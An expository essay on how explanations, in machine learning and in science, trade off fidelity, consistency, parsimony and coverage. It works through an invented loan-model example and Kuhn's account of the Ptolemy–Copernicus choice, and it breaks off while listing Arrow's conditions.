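# Fidelity, consistency, parsimony and coverage: why explanations have no single order of priorities

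## Four demands on an explanation and what it means to rank them

An explanation is an account of why something happened or how something works. Philosophers of science have long listed the qualities that make one explanation better than another, which they call explanatory virtues. *A Brief Summary of Explanatory Virtues* (Zukerman, 2024) lists about twenty. Computer scientists now keep such lists too. Many programs that predict who will repay a loan or fall ill are too large for anyone to read, and a research field called explainable AI (XAI) tries to give reasons for their outputs.

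A desideratum (plural desiderata) is a property that people want an explanation to have. Four desiderata recur in both fields. Fidelity is how accurately an explanation represents what it explains. Consistency means that the explanation agrees with itself, with what people already know, and from case to case. Parsimony is how little the explanation contains. Coverage is how many cases it applies to.

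Fidelity, consistency, parsimony and coverage are each hard to object to alone, but they can conflict, as when the shorter explanation is also the less faithful one and somebody has to choose. In *Explainability Fact Sheets*, Sokol and Flach (2020) ask whether all the properties that XAI researchers want are equally important, and whether they are compatible. To answer, we first need to be clear about what the properties are and what ranking them would involve.

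### Two kinds of machine explanation

A machine-learning model is a program that has learnt from past cases to turn a set of inputs, called features, into an output. A lending model might take an applicant's income, debts and years in the current job, and return a probability of default.

A feature attribution gives each feature a number for how much it mattered to the output. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) defines it as a list of K numbers for a model with K features. Some methods allow negative numbers for features that pushed the output the other way. For one refused applicant, the list might be debts 0.6, income 0.3 and years in job −0.1. Those three numbers alone are not enough to work out what the model would output for a different applicant.

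A surrogate is a second, simpler model, such as a short decision tree or a handful of if-then rules, that researchers fit to the outputs of the original model. A global surrogate imitates the original everywhere, while a local one imitates it only near a single case. Surrogates and attributions can overlap. LIME, a widely used method, fits a simple formula around one case and then reads the attributions off that formula.

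### Fidelity

Suppose a mechanic says a car would not start because the battery was flat. If the real cause was a failed starter motor, the explanation is unfaithful, however sensible it sounds.

A surrogate's fidelity is easy to measure by running it and the original model on the same cases and counting how often they agree. A surrogate that matches the lending model on 920 of 1,000 applicants has a fidelity of 92%. An attribution produces no output of its own to compare, so researchers change the input instead. They replace the features it ranks highest with neutral baseline values and measure how far the model's output moves. If the output barely moves, the top-ranked features did not matter. Then they do the reverse, keeping only the top features and neutralising the rest. If the output moves a lot, the attribution has left out something that matters. Subhash and colleagues write the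 two tests as |f(x) − f(x without the top features)|, where a large value is good, and |f(x) − f(x with only the top features)|, where a small value is good. They warn that the choice of baseline strongly affects both results.

So an explanation can fail even the single demand of fidelity in two ways, which need not matter equally. There are also many rival tests of fidelity. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, sorts the proposed measures into 41 groups. Of these, 18 directly target fidelity, but there is still no accepted way to quantify it.

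Fidelity to a model differs from truth about the world. Suppose a medical model has learned from faulty records that people with a family history of heart disease live longer. A faithful explanation of its output will list that history as a good sign, which correctly describes the model even though it is false of the human body. Dembinsky and colleagues leave accuracy about the world off their list of desiderata because they are judging explanations of models. Subhash and colleagues argue that a faithful explanation succeeds when it exposes an implausible model. A scientific theory explains the world directly, so its fidelity is its fit with the evidence.

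### Consistency

This word covers three properties, and an explanation can have any one of them without the others.

The first demand is that an explanation not contradict itself. A doctor violates it by attributing a rash to an allergy and then saying that the patient has no allergies. A set of rules violates it if one rule outputs "approve" and another outputs "refuse" for the same applicant. The measure is the number of cases to which rules with opposite outputs both apply. Zukerman points out, though, that an explanation can include a statement that the model's output looks wrong for the case at hand and still be internally consistent.

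The second demand is consistency, meaning agreement with accepted knowledge. A plumber's account of a leak should not require water to run uphill, and an attribution that counts high maintenance costs in a car's favour will make people suspicious. The usual test compares the explanation with the reasons human experts would mark as relevant. But as Dembinsky and colleagues say, there is no reason to assume that a model relies on the same reasons as people, so a faithful explanation of a model that relies on different ones will score badly. Consistency in this sense can therefore conflict with fidelity.

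The third is stability: similar cases get similar explanations. Picture a teacher who gives two nearly identical essays the same mark, one for its argument and the other for its spelling. The machine version is a pair of applicants who differ by ten dollars of income and get the same output, while the attribution blames debts for one and job history for the other. To measure stability, researchers nudge the input x to every nearby point x′ within some small distance r and record the largest change in the explanation E:

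max ‖E(x′) − E(x)‖, over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r

A variant divides the change in the explanation by the size of the nudge, which catches abrupt jumps between very similar cases. Neither measure is very useful alone, because an explanation that never changes gets a perfect score, and an explanation should change where the model's output flips between two neighbouring cases.

Stability can also mean that explanations stay similar when a model is retrained. A bank that refits its model on the same data may find that the outputs hardly change while the explanations do. Sokol and Flach consider this a fault to investigate, since they want explanations to reflect the underlying phenomenon rather than an accident of one model. Dembinsky and colleagues don't consider it a fault, arguing that two models can reach the same outputs in different ways, in which case faithful explanations of them should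 differ. Both positions are reasonable, and which one a reader prefers probably depends on whether they want to learn about lending or about this particular model.

### Parsimony and coverage

"Second left after the church" is a more parsimonious way to give directions than a list of every building on the way. We can measure the complexity of a decision tree by its depth or number of branches, a set of rules by its number of conditions, and a formula by its number of nonzero terms. Attributions are harder to measure because almost every feature gets at least a small score. One solution is to convert the scores into shares p of their total size and compute the entropy, −Σ p ln p. The entropy is 0 if one feature has all the weight, and ln 4, or about 1.39, if four features share it equally. Subhash and colleagues call this measure convenient to compute but doubt that it always matches how people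 think of complexity.

Philosophers place a restriction on parsimony that the machine-learning measures leave out. In Zukerman's summary, a theory is simpler than its rival if it explains *the same facts* with fewer theoretical requirements, so a theory doesn't count as simpler just because it explains less. A count of conditions doesn't reflect how much an explanation covers, which is why a worthless explanation can score best on parsimony.

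Coverage is the share of cases or phenomena that an explanation applies to. "Bread rises because of yeast" covers most loaves but not soda bread. Zukerman quotes a machine-learning example in which a model rates cars. The explanation is that a car is acceptable because it has four doors and a large boot, and the model accepts 70 of the 80 cars with those two features. If the data held 400 cars, the explanation's coverage would be 80 out of 400, or 20%. The other fraction, 70 out of 80, measures fidelity, which is how often the rule matches the model where the rule applies. Dropping the large boot makes the rule shorter and can only raise its coverage or leave it unchanged, but the shorter rule may not match the model as often.

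Dembinsky and colleagues use "coverage" to mean something much easier to achieve. For them, an explanation method has full coverage if it returns some explanation for every input. An attribution method can therefore have full coverage of all 400 cars even if no single attribution holds for more than one car.

### One word for several properties, several words for one

"Completeness" is used even less consistently. Sokol and Flach use it to mean how well an explanation carries over to other cases, which is coverage. Dembinsky and colleagues use it to mean how much of the model's reasoning the explanation captures, and treat it as part of fidelity. In some of the work that Subhash and colleagues review, an attribution is complete when its numbers add up exactly to the change in the model's output. Philosophers call a theory complete when it explains more observations than its rivals do.

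Different papers also use different names for the same property. What one calls robustness, another calls stability, and Subhash and colleagues report that some call it fidelity. Philosophers are inconsistent in their terms too. According to Zukerman, Peter Lipton used "precision" to mean fit with the evidence, while Stathis Psillos used it to mean plausible causes.

Timo Speith found nearly 250 proposed properties of explanations in 160 publications, according to a talk included in *Explainability in Focus*, Stumpf, Teso and Daly's report on a 2025 Dagstuhl seminar. Speith called the count preliminary and complained of synonyms and overlapping terms, so the number of distinct properties must be much smaller. Dembinsky and colleagues arrive at only seven desiderata for measures from 362 sources. Subhash and colleagues fit almost all the properties they found into four groups, which match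 the four desiderata used here except that evenness of quality across groups of people replaces coverage.

This is a problem for anyone who wants to rank desiderata. Two researchers who both put "completeness" first may want opposite things, while one who puts "soundness" first may agree with one who puts "faithfulness" first.

### Four ways of setting priorities

People who say that one desideratum "comes first" can mean several different rules.

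A strict order of importance ranks explanations by the first desideratum and uses the second only to break ties. The advantage is that nobody has to decide how much fidelity to give up for a shorter explanation. But finely measured scores almost never tie, so if fidelity comes first, parsimony almost never affects the ranking. For example, an explanation with a fidelity of 0.951 and forty conditions beats one with a fidelity of 0.950 and three conditions.

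A weighted sum multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. LIME chooses its explanations this way, by minimising error + λ × complexity, where error is the mismatch with the model near the case in question and λ (lambda) is a number the user sets. With λ at 0.01, LIME accepts one more unit of complexity only if it cuts the error by more than 0.01. The choice of explanation depends on λ, and Dembinsky and colleagues find no consensus on how to combine scores.

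Under a threshold rule, an explanation must reach a minimum on one desideratum before anything else counts. Effective complexity, one measure of parsimony for attributions, includes a threshold because it is the smallest number of features that keeps the expected error below a tolerance. Stumpf and colleagues similarly recommend that researchers check that an explanation is technically sound before they try it on people. However, few existing measures have an agreed figure for "good enough", and researchers also need a second rule to choose among the explanations that pass.

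The last approach is to show people all the Pareto-optimal explanations and let them choose. An explanation is Pareto-optimal if no other is at least as good on every desideratum and better on at least one. Sokol and Flach do something similar with their fact sheets, which they compare to food labels. Each sheet describes an explanation method under five headings (what it applies to, how people operate it, how usable its explanations are, how safe it is, and how its makers validated it) and leaves the choice of method to the reader.

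These rules can disagree completely. Take three explanations of a spam filter, with made-up scores from 0 to 1:

| Explanation | Fidelity | Parsimony |
|---|---|---|
| Full printout of the filter | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| The same short sentence for every email | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| A page of rules | 0.45 | 0.45 |

A strict order selects the printout if fidelity comes first and the sentence if parsimony does. A threshold of 0.4 on both desiderata leaves only the page of rules. All three explanations are Pareto-optimal. Most people would want the page of rules, but a weighted sum, which is a common way of combining scores, never selects it, whatever the weights. If fidelity has weight w and parsimony 1 − w, the page scores 0.45, the printout w and the sentence 1 − w, and at least one of the last two scores is always 0.5 or more.

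### Three claims that sound alike

"There is no single order of priorities" can mean at least three things.

The weakest claim is that the demands conflict, so an explanation cannot maximize all of them at once. Subhash and colleagues conclude from the literature that no single explanation has all the properties. The demands do not always conflict, however. A model small enough to read is its own explanation, both short and perfectly faithful. Under some conditions, averaging the explanations of neighbouring cases also makes them both more stable and more faithful.

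A stronger claim is that no one order is right for every use. Conflict between the demands is not enough to establish this, because someone could accept that fidelity and parsimony often clash and still hold that fidelity should always win. Subhash and colleagues support the claim with two uses that have different needs. A loan applicant wants a short list of things to change, and every item on it must work. A scientist studying a model of protein interactions can rule out false leads but worries about missing a real one, and so will accept a longer explanation. This is an argument from plausible needs, not an experiment, but it is hard to see how one order could serve both people.

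The strongest claim is that no order is right even for one use. This could be true because the right rule for that use is a trade-off, such as giving up a little fidelity for a lot of brevity, in which case there may still be a best explanation. It could also be true because nothing settles how much fidelity to give up for brevity, in which case there may be no best explanation. The strongest claim implies the middle one but not vice versa, since applicants might have one correct order and scientists another.

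Writers shift between these claims. Dembinsky and colleagues call an exact ordering implausible because it depends on the setting, which is the middle claim. Yet in the same passage they give a rough hierarchy, with fidelity as the foundation, then the forms of stability, then parsimony and fit with human expectations, and coverage near the end as a bonus. They put fidelity first because an explanation without it could be completely arbitrary. That is a good reason to require a minimum level of fidelity, but it does not show that a little more fidelity should always outweigh a lot more parsimony.

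Sokol and Flach answer their two questions by saying that many of the properties cannot be had together and that the importance of each often depends on the application. They cite a study of explanations for music recommendations, in which Todd Kulesza and colleagues found that both soundness (agreement with the model) and completeness matter, and advised choosing completeness when the two clash. They also cite a reply by Malin Eiband and colleagues, who said that this is not universal and depends largely on the domain. The reply bears only on the middle claim, so Kulesza's order could still be right for music recommendations.

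## One loan model and four explanations: how weights and omissions change the best one

An argument like the one over music recommendations is hard to settle without rival explanations to compare, so this section uses an invented case with invented scores. A bank decides on loans with a model made of if-then rules, with 400 conditions in all. The bank has run the model on 1,000 past applicants, and its staff have written four explanations of what the model does.

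Explanation A is the full rule list. B is a decision tree with 12 conditions that matches the model's decision for 900 of the 1,000 applicants. C is a single rule with two conditions: the model refuses applicants whose debts exceed half their income and whose credit file is less than two years old. That rule applies to 150 applicants, and the model refused 147 of them. D has one condition, a credit score cut-off, with refusal below and approval above. It matches the model's decision for 780 applicants.

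| Explanation | Fidelity | Coverage | Parsimony | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: full rule list, 400 conditions | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 |
| B: tree, 12 conditions | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.6 | 0.70 |
| C: rule for some refusals, 2 conditions | 0.98 | 0.15 | 0.9 | 0.80 |
| D: rule for everyone, 1 condition | 0.78 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.95 |

Consistency here means stability only. The bank picks pairs of applicants with almost identical files and counts how often both get the same reason. Parsimony is 1 − log(conditions) / log(400), rounded to one decimal place. Each doubling of the number of conditions lowers the score by about 0.12 before rounding.

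Explanations like C exist in practice. Peng, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining with Greater Support*, study them on credit records that the scoring company FICO released to researchers. One of their examples covers 594 people with an external risk estimate of 63 or lower and an average of 48 months or less on file, and the prediction for every one of them was default. (Elsewhere they give different figures for the same two conditions, so the example is better as an illustration of the form than as a finding.)

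All four of the bank's explanations are Pareto-optimal, so the bank would lose something by discarding any of them. A is the most faithful, and D is the shortest and the most consistent. B is more faithful than D and much shorter than A, and it covers far more people than C. C is more faithful than B or D, and it is shorter and more consistent than A.

### Every strict order picks A or D

Four desiderata can be ordered in 24 ways. Fidelity comes first in six, and A wins all six. Parsimony comes first in another six and consistency in six more, and D wins all twelve. In the remaining six, coverage comes first and A, B and D tie at 1.00, so the second desideratum breaks the tie. A wins if it is fidelity (two orders), and D wins otherwise (four orders). In total, A wins 8 orders and D wins 16.

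B and C never win under a strict order of priorities, which can only select an explanation that is best, or tied for best, on the first criterion. C comes second on fidelity, parsimony and consistency, so it loses when any of them comes first. B ties for first on coverage but then loses every tie-break, to A on fidelity and to D on parsimony and consistency.

Rounding the scores helps a little. With fidelity rounded to the nearest tenth, A and C tie at 1.0, so C comes out best when fidelity is ranked first and parsimony second. But the result then depends on the choice of rounding. Rounding to the nearest tenth means deciding that 0.02 of fidelity is worth giving up for a shorter rule, which is the kind of judgement a strict order was supposed to avoid.

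### Weights can pick any of the four

| Weights (fidelity, coverage, parsimony, consistency) | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.05, 0.05 | **0.925** | 0.895 | 0.801 | 0.8435 |
| 0.60, 0.25, 0.15, 0 | 0.85 | **0.88** | 0.7605 | 0.868 |
| 0.50, 0, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.775 | **0.915** | 0.8775 |
| 0.25 each | 0.625 | 0.80 | 0.7075 | **0.9325** |

Each row has a plausible use. The weights that make A best might suit an auditor who has weeks to look for one unlawful rule among hundreds. The weights that make B best might suit a branch manager who needs to know roughly how the model treats everybody. She never compares near-identical files, so she gives consistency no weight.

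The weights that make C the best explanation suit a letter to a refused applicant whom the rule covers. He has no reason to care that the rule leaves out 850 other people, and in many places the law requires the bank to explain the refusal to him. With equal weights, D is the best explanation, and it could serve as a line on the bank's website for people wondering whether to apply. But equal weights are also an easy default for anyone who hasn't thought about how the explanation will be used, and D is wrong for 220 people in 1,000.

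These pairings are guesses about what people need, although there is some evidence for the auditor's. *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (Tadesse, Hüyük et al., 2024) cites a study in which people checking models for compliance did better with faithful explanations.

A small change in the weights can also change the winner. B beats D by only 0.012 in the second row. If the manager moves 0.03 of weight from fidelity to parsimony, D wins by 0.8746 to 0.871. I doubt many managers could say whether they want a fidelity weight of 0.60 or 0.57.

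A weighted sum can also fail to select a Pareto-optimal explanation whatever the weights, as happened with the page of rules for the spam filter. Suppose B matched the model for 860 applicants instead of 900. B would still be Pareto-optimal, but a blend of 40% of A's scores and 60% of D's comes to 0.868, 1.00, 0.60 and 0.77, which equals or beats B on everything. So either A or D would score at least as high as B under any weights. *Pareto Optimization or Cascaded Weighted Sum* (2022) describes how this depends on the shape of the front formed by the Pareto-optimal options. If the front is convex (bulges outwards), some set of weights will select each option, but if it has a dent, weighted sums can miss the options inside it.

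B does better with thresholds. If the bank sets minimums of 0.85 for fidelity, 0.9 for coverage and 0.65 for consistency, only B is left, because D fails on fidelity, C on coverage and A on consistency. B would pass even with 860 matches. This rule gives fidelity a kind of priority, since D fails however short it is, but A's last tenth of fidelity doesn't outweigh 388 extra conditions. The result depends on the minimums, though. None of the four passes if the consistency minimum is 0.75, and both A and B pass if there is no consistency minimum.

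### A weight means nothing without a scale

With weights of 0.70, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.02, A scores 0.910 and beats B, which scores 0.892. Suppose a colleague instead measures parsimony as 1 minus the number of conditions divided by 400. A's parsimony is still 0, but B's rises from 0.6 to 0.97. This raises B's total to 0.922, so B wins even though the weights and explanations haven't changed.

Both scales are reasonable. On the bank's original scale, going from one condition to two counts as much as going from 200 to 400. On the colleague's scale, each added condition counts the same, which makes sense if each one takes the same time to read. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) makes the related point that the trade-offs between fidelity, robustness and complexity depend partly on how researchers turn each property into a formula.

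Weights set how much of one criterion makes up for a loss in another. With weights of 0.60 for fidelity and 0.15 for parsimony, a gain of 0.01 in fidelity offsets a loss of 0.04 in parsimony. Nobody can judge whether that trade is reasonable without knowing what 0.04 of parsimony means. People who say that fidelity is "four times as important" as parsimony usually have no such trade in mind.

Governments have the same problem when they compare policies. The UK government's guidance for analysts, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, rules out weights based on importance alone. In its example, a family buying a car cares a great deal about safety, but should give it a low weight if all the cars on the shortlist are about equally safe, because safety then hardly helps them choose. The guidance recommends "swing weighting", in which analysts score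 the worst option on each criterion 0 and the best 100, then ask people how much the swing from worst to best matters to them.

For the bank, fidelity ranges from 0.78 to 1.00, a swing of 220 applicants in 1,000. Coverage ranges from 0.15 to 1.00, a swing of 850. A manager can compare these two swings more easily than she can compare "fidelity" with "coverage".

But the rescaling does harm if people keep their old weights. If the manager keeps weights of 0.60, 0.25, 0.15 and 0, and stretches each column so that the worst explanation gets 0 and the best gets 1, B's fidelity of 0.90 becomes 0.545, its total falls to 0.667, and A wins with 0.85. A misprinted copy of D, with "approve" and "refuse" swapped, would match the model for only 220 people. Nobody would choose it, but adding it as a fifth explanation stretches the fidelity scale downwards. B's fidelity then becomes 0.872 and its total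 rises to 0.863, which puts B back ahead of A.

The remedy is to ask for the weights again whenever the range changes, with a wider range of fidelity getting a larger weight. People don't make this adjustment by themselves, at least when simply asked how important each thing is. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* reports two experiments in which weights obtained this way did not respond to the range of outcomes. This is a reason to distrust any ranking of desiderata based on asking people which matter most.

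### Leaving one demand out

Giving a desideratum a weight of zero is the extreme case, and it shows what each one is for.

**Without parsimony**, a model of any size can serve as its own explanation, so the bank could answer every request for an explanation by sending out 400 conditions. Explanation A is then perfect on fidelity and coverage, and its only remaining flaw is that similar applicants get different reasons.

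How much this matters depends on the size of the model, which the bank also chose. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) describes a scoring model for the FICO records that sorts 23 facts about a person into ten groups, scores each group and combines the results. The paper reports an accuracy of 73.8%, against 70.5% to 73.1% for neural networks using the same inputs. All of these results are modest, since about half the people in the data would default. But a lender using a model like this could show applicants the actual model, with little or no loss of accuracy compared with the neural networks.

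**Without coverage**, C looks very good and even narrower rules look better. In a real example, one of Peng and colleagues' methods searches for the shortest rule that explains a given person's result and has no exceptions in the data, regardless of how many other people it covers. With 1,000 applicants, the rules it found covered between three and four people on average, so a typical rule was close to a description of the individual.

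Peng and colleagues then maximised the number of people covered, with at most four conditions and still no exceptions, and the average rose to 30. When they let up to 15% of the people covered be exceptions, the average rose to 156, about five times as many. They call the share of covered people who fit the rule "consistency"; this report calls it fidelity, so the minimum fidelity fell from 100% to 85%. With 10,000 applicants, the rules without exceptions covered only about 22 people, presumably because a larger group contains more exceptions.

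**Without consistency**, A's only remaining fault is its length. The bank could also write a separate, accurate explanation for each applicant, and two sisters with nearly the same file might get unrelated reasons for the same refusal. But people assume an explanation also holds for cases like their own. If one sister pays off a debt because the other's letter gave debt as the reason, she may be wasting her money. Subhash and colleagues add that unstable explanations are open to manipulation, since an attacker can get the explanation he wants by changing the input imperceptibly. However, researchers have proved that consistency conflicts with other demands for some ways of ranking a model's features.

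**Without fidelity**, the bank can tell every applicant, "The model considered all the information in your application." Because that sentence applies to all 1,000 applicants, is as short as D and never changes, it scores 1.00 on coverage, parsimony and consistency, which beats even D. Tadesse and colleagues propose a method for building feature attributions that adds up penalties for infidelity, instability, unevenness and complexity. It would fail in a similar way if the infidelity penalty had a weight of zero. The best attribution would then give every feature a score of 0 in every case, because that makes all the other penalties zero.

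Fidelity therefore differs from the other three criteria, because an explanation chosen without regard to it needn't have anything to do with the model. That is why Dembinsky and colleagues put fidelity first. Leaving out parsimony, coverage or consistency may produce a winner that is too long, too narrow or too erratic to use, but it is still an explanation of the model.

A small weight on fidelity isn't enough to prevent this. If all four weights are 0.25 and the empty sentence gets 0 for fidelity, its total is 0.75, which is lower than the totals for B and D but higher than those for C (0.7075) and the complete and exact rule list (0.625).

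The problem is adding the scores up. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), written for British civil servants, says this works only if the trade-off between any two criteria doesn't depend on the level of a third. Explanations don't meet that condition. When fidelity is 0.95, most people would give up some coverage for a much shorter rule, but when fidelity is 0, neither coverage nor brevity is worth anything. When strength on one criterion can't make up for weakness on another, the guide suggests setting absolute minimums before adding up the scores. A minimum for fidelity rules out the empty sentence, and the bank can still use weights to choose among the explanations that pass.

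### Methods that leave the choice to the user

The bank had four finished explanations to choose from. Some researchers instead build the explanation to order, after the user has stated the priorities.

The method of Tadesse and colleagues does this with weights. Suppose the model's output rises by 2 for each extra unit of income for one applicant and by 6 for another, similar applicant. A faithful attribution would give income a score of 2 in the first case and 6 in the second. A stable one would give both the same score. With equal weights on fidelity and stability, the method picks the scores a and b that minimise

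(a − 2)² + (b − 6)² + 2(a − b)²

The last term is multiplied by 2 because the method compares each applicant with the other. The solution is a = 3.6 and b = 4.4. With no weight on stability, the scores are 2 and 6, and as that weight grows, both approach 4. The user can choose any compromise between these extremes, but none is exactly true of either applicant. The conflict disappears if the model is linear, because income then has the same effect for everyone. Tadesse and colleagues point out that only linear models allow all four of their properties to be at their best together.

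Older methods such as LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages the model's slopes over many points near the case being explained) make the same trade-off implicitly, through a setting for the size of the neighbourhood. Tadesse and colleagues used simple formulas to test whether a larger neighbourhood makes explanations more stable but less faithful. On a cubic, more smoothing in SmoothGrad reduced fidelity and did not improve stability as they measured it. On an exponential, changing the setting could reduce both fidelity and stability. Users of these tools may therefore give up one property without gaining the other.

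Li, Cummings and Mintz (2020), in *Optimal Local Explainer Aggregation for Interpretable Prediction*, use thresholds. They start with many local surrogates and combine some of them into an explanation that covers as many cases as possible. The user sets a minimum fidelity φ and a maximum number of surrogates K, and the program solves

maximise coverage, subject to fidelity ≥ φ and number of surrogates ≤ K

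Li and colleagues define the fidelity of the whole set of surrogates as the fidelity of its worst member. If they used an average, the set could score well even if one surrogate were bad, and they had medical uses in mind, where every patient should get a minimum standard of care.

The bank could apply the same rule to its four explanations, with a limit on conditions in place of K. With φ at 0.85 and at most 12 conditions, the rule picks B. With φ at 0.95, only C qualifies, and coverage drops from 100% to 15%.

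Li and colleagues found a similar but smaller drop in real data. Their model sorted 779 people into five groups, four for different courses of Parkinson's disease and one for people without it. Single decision trees that had to cover everyone matched the model about 70% of the time. With φ at 0.9, the combined surrogates reached 90% but covered only 40 to 50% of the cases, leaving the rest without an explanation.

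When the model only had to predict whether a person had Parkinson's at all, the conflict disappeared. The combined surrogates did no better than the single trees on either fidelity or coverage, so there was no reason to give up any coverage. Li and colleagues suggest giving more weight to coverage when diagnosing problems in the model, and to fidelity when explaining particular predictions to the people affected. They don't test this advice, but it fits the bank's case, where the manager needs B and the refused applicant is better off with C.

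All of these methods explain a model without changing it, whereas *Wrapper Boxes* (Su, Li and Lease, 2023) changes part of the model. A neural network that classifies text turns each text into a list of numbers and, in a last step, turns those numbers into a label. *Wrapper Boxes* replaces the last step with a simpler method. In one version, the program finds the training examples whose numbers are closest to those of the new text and picks the most common label among them. It then presents those examples as the explanation.

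The model should also perform well. Suppose that 50 examples vote. Showing the user all 50 is faithful but long. Showing only 5 of them is short but leaves out 45 votes that counted. Letting only 5 examples vote and showing all 5 is short and faithful, but the verdicts may be wrong more often. Each option gives up parsimony, fidelity or performance, respectively, to keep the other two.

Swapping the last step had little effect on performance. Su and colleagues tested the swap in three language models on two tasks, detecting toxic statements and judging whether one sentence follows from another. With the nearest-neighbour vote, accuracy changed by less than 1% in either direction, and the largest fall for any of their versions was 2.8%. They have not yet studied how many examples real users want to see.

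The examples explain the wrapper, not the neural network whose last step it replaced. They are faithful only if the bank uses the wrapper to make its decisions. If the bank used the network for decisions and the wrapper only to write the letters, the letters would explain a different model from the one that made the decisions.

Su and colleagues also tested a way for people to contest a decision, by finding a set of training examples whose removal would reverse it. A smaller set is easier to inspect. On the toxic statements, the nearest-neighbour version found such a set for every test case, with a median size of 211 examples. The decision-tree version found one for only 12% of the cases, but the median size was 24, so a user would have to choose between coverage and parsimony. On the sentence task, a user would not face that choice, because the nearest-neighbour version covered every case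 and had smaller sets, with a median of 77.5 examples against 89 for the decision-tree version.

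## Ptolemy and Copernicus: whether one rule can combine the virtues of a theory

The bank could at least score each of its explanations. Scientists choosing between theories often have no scores, and philosophers have argued for almost fifty years about whether any rule could determine the choice. The argument goes back to Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science whose critics had accused him of reducing scientific change to mob psychology. In *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, Kuhn (1977) replied by setting out what scientists look for in a theory.

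He named five values. A theory should be accurate, with consequences that agree with existing observations and experiments. It should be consistent with itself and with accepted theories about related matters. It should have broad scope, reaching well beyond the facts its author set out to explain. It should be simple, bringing order to phenomena that would otherwise look unconnected. And it should be fruitful, leading researchers to new phenomena or relationships they had missed.

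The first four correspond to fidelity, consistency (without stability), coverage and parsimony. Fruitfulness matches none of these, because it concerns what researchers will later be able to do with a theory. Kuhn agreed with his critics that all five values guide scientists, but he denied that sharing them is enough to make scientists agree. One of his main examples was the choice between Ptolemy's and Copernicus's systems of astronomy.

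### The two astronomies

Ptolemy, who worked in Alexandria in the second century, put a motionless Earth at the centre of the universe. Copernicus published a rival system in 1543, in which the Earth and the other planets circle the Sun. Both had to explain why planets sometimes seem to reverse direction. Mars, for example, usually drifts one way against the stars, but every couple of years it stops and moves backwards for a couple of months before resuming its usual course. Ptolemy explained this with two circles, a small one that carries the planet and a large one that carries the small one round the Earth. Copernicus needed only one circle for each planet to explain it. In his system the Earth overtakes Mars, and Mars seems to slide backwards, as a slower car does when we pass it.

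The two systems were about equally accurate. Kuhn says that Copernicus's system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Johannes Kepler drastically revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus's death. In *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values*, a chapter of *The Material Theory of Induction*, the philosopher John Norton says that Copernicus's system was slightly more accurate because it used more recent observations, but that a Ptolemaic astronomer could have matched it by adjusting the old system.

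Consistency favoured Ptolemy. Both systems were internally consistent, but his also fit the accepted physics, which relied on a motionless central Earth to explain why stones fall, how water pumps work and why clouds drift slowly. Nobody yet had a physics in which the Earth could move without leaving clouds and falling stones behind.

Which system was simpler depended on what people counted. Calculating a planet's position on a given night took about as much labour in either system, but explaining the general pattern of the motions took one circle per planet for Copernicus and two for Ptolemy. Kuhn says that the count of circles was vital to the choices of Kepler and Galileo, though professional astronomers, whose job was to calculate positions, would more naturally have compared the labour. Norton also counts coincidences. In Ptolemy's system, motion on one of each planet's two circles is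 synchronised with the Sun's for no apparent reason, whereas in Copernicus's, all these matching motions are a single motion of the Earth, which we mistake for the planets' own.

The intended use of the system mattered too. Andreas Osiander, who oversaw the printing of Copernicus's book, slipped in a preface saying that its hypotheses need not be true or even probable, as long as they gave a reliable basis for calculation. A reader who followed this advice could ignore the conflict with physics, since falling stones are a problem only for someone who believes that the Earth moves. But such a reader would also have little reason to value the absence of coincidences. Both the conflict and the absence of coincidences mattered a great deal to readers who wanted to know how the heavens are really arranged.

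Early Copernicans gave up a working physics and had no full replacement until Isaac Newton's, more than a century later. The astronomer Tycho Brahe tried to avoid this loss with a third system, in which the other planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles a motionless Earth.

### Vague values and different weights

Kuhn gives two reasons why people who share the five values may still choose different theories. One is that each value is imprecise, as we have just seen with simplicity. Accuracy can be imprecise too. In the eighteenth century, the oxygen theory of burning accounted for the weights of substances before and after a reaction, while the rival phlogiston theory explained why metals resemble one another more than their ores do. A chemist who wanted the more accurate theory first had to decide which facts mattered more.

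The other reason is that people give the values different weights. Two astronomers could agree that Ptolemy's theory was more consistent and Copernicus's simpler, and still disagree about which value was more important. Kuhn concluded that there is no neutral algorithm for choosing theories, and that neither astronomer is necessarily irrational. Okasha (2011) points out in *Theory Choice and Social Choice* that this means there is no *unique* algorithm. Kuhn thought there were many acceptable algorithms and nothing to single out the right one.

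Okasha suggests that the problem of imprecision reduces to the problem of weights. If "simplicity" could mean fewer circles or less labour, we can treat these as two criteria and ask how much each should count. This works for one person who cares about both, but less well when two people disagree about what simplicity is, because each thinks the other's measure is the wrong one and would leave it out.

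Norton's deeper complaint is that Kuhn discusses how scientists weigh the criteria but never asks whether the criteria lead to the truth. Calling them "values" suggests that scientists may choose them freely. But if they are means of finding true theories, the world determines which of them work, just as it determines that reading entrails does not. Some weights would then be better than others, whatever anyone preferred.

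Norton doesn't think this opens the way to one correct rule for all of science. In his view, simplicity stands in for background facts about a particular subject, and any principle that favours simpler theories will fail somewhere outside the area where those facts hold. So even someone who rejects Kuhn's tolerance can doubt that one order of priorities suits every field.

### Criteria as voters

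Okasha noticed that choosing a theory has the same form as an election. Voters rank candidates, and a rule combines their rankings into one result. Scientists can likewise rank theories separately by accuracy, simplicity and scope, and they need one overall ranking. If we treat each criterion as a voter, a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951 seems to apply.

Arrow asked for a rule that meets four conditions:

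- It gives an overall ranking whatever rankings go into it (unrestricted domain).
- If one theory beats another on every criterion, it comes out ahead overall (the Pareto condition).
- The overall order of two theories depends only on how those two rank against each other on each criterion, and not on where a third theory stands (independence of irrelevant alternatives).
- No criterion is a dictator. A dictator is a criterion on which the better theory always comes out ahead overall, however badly it does on the others.

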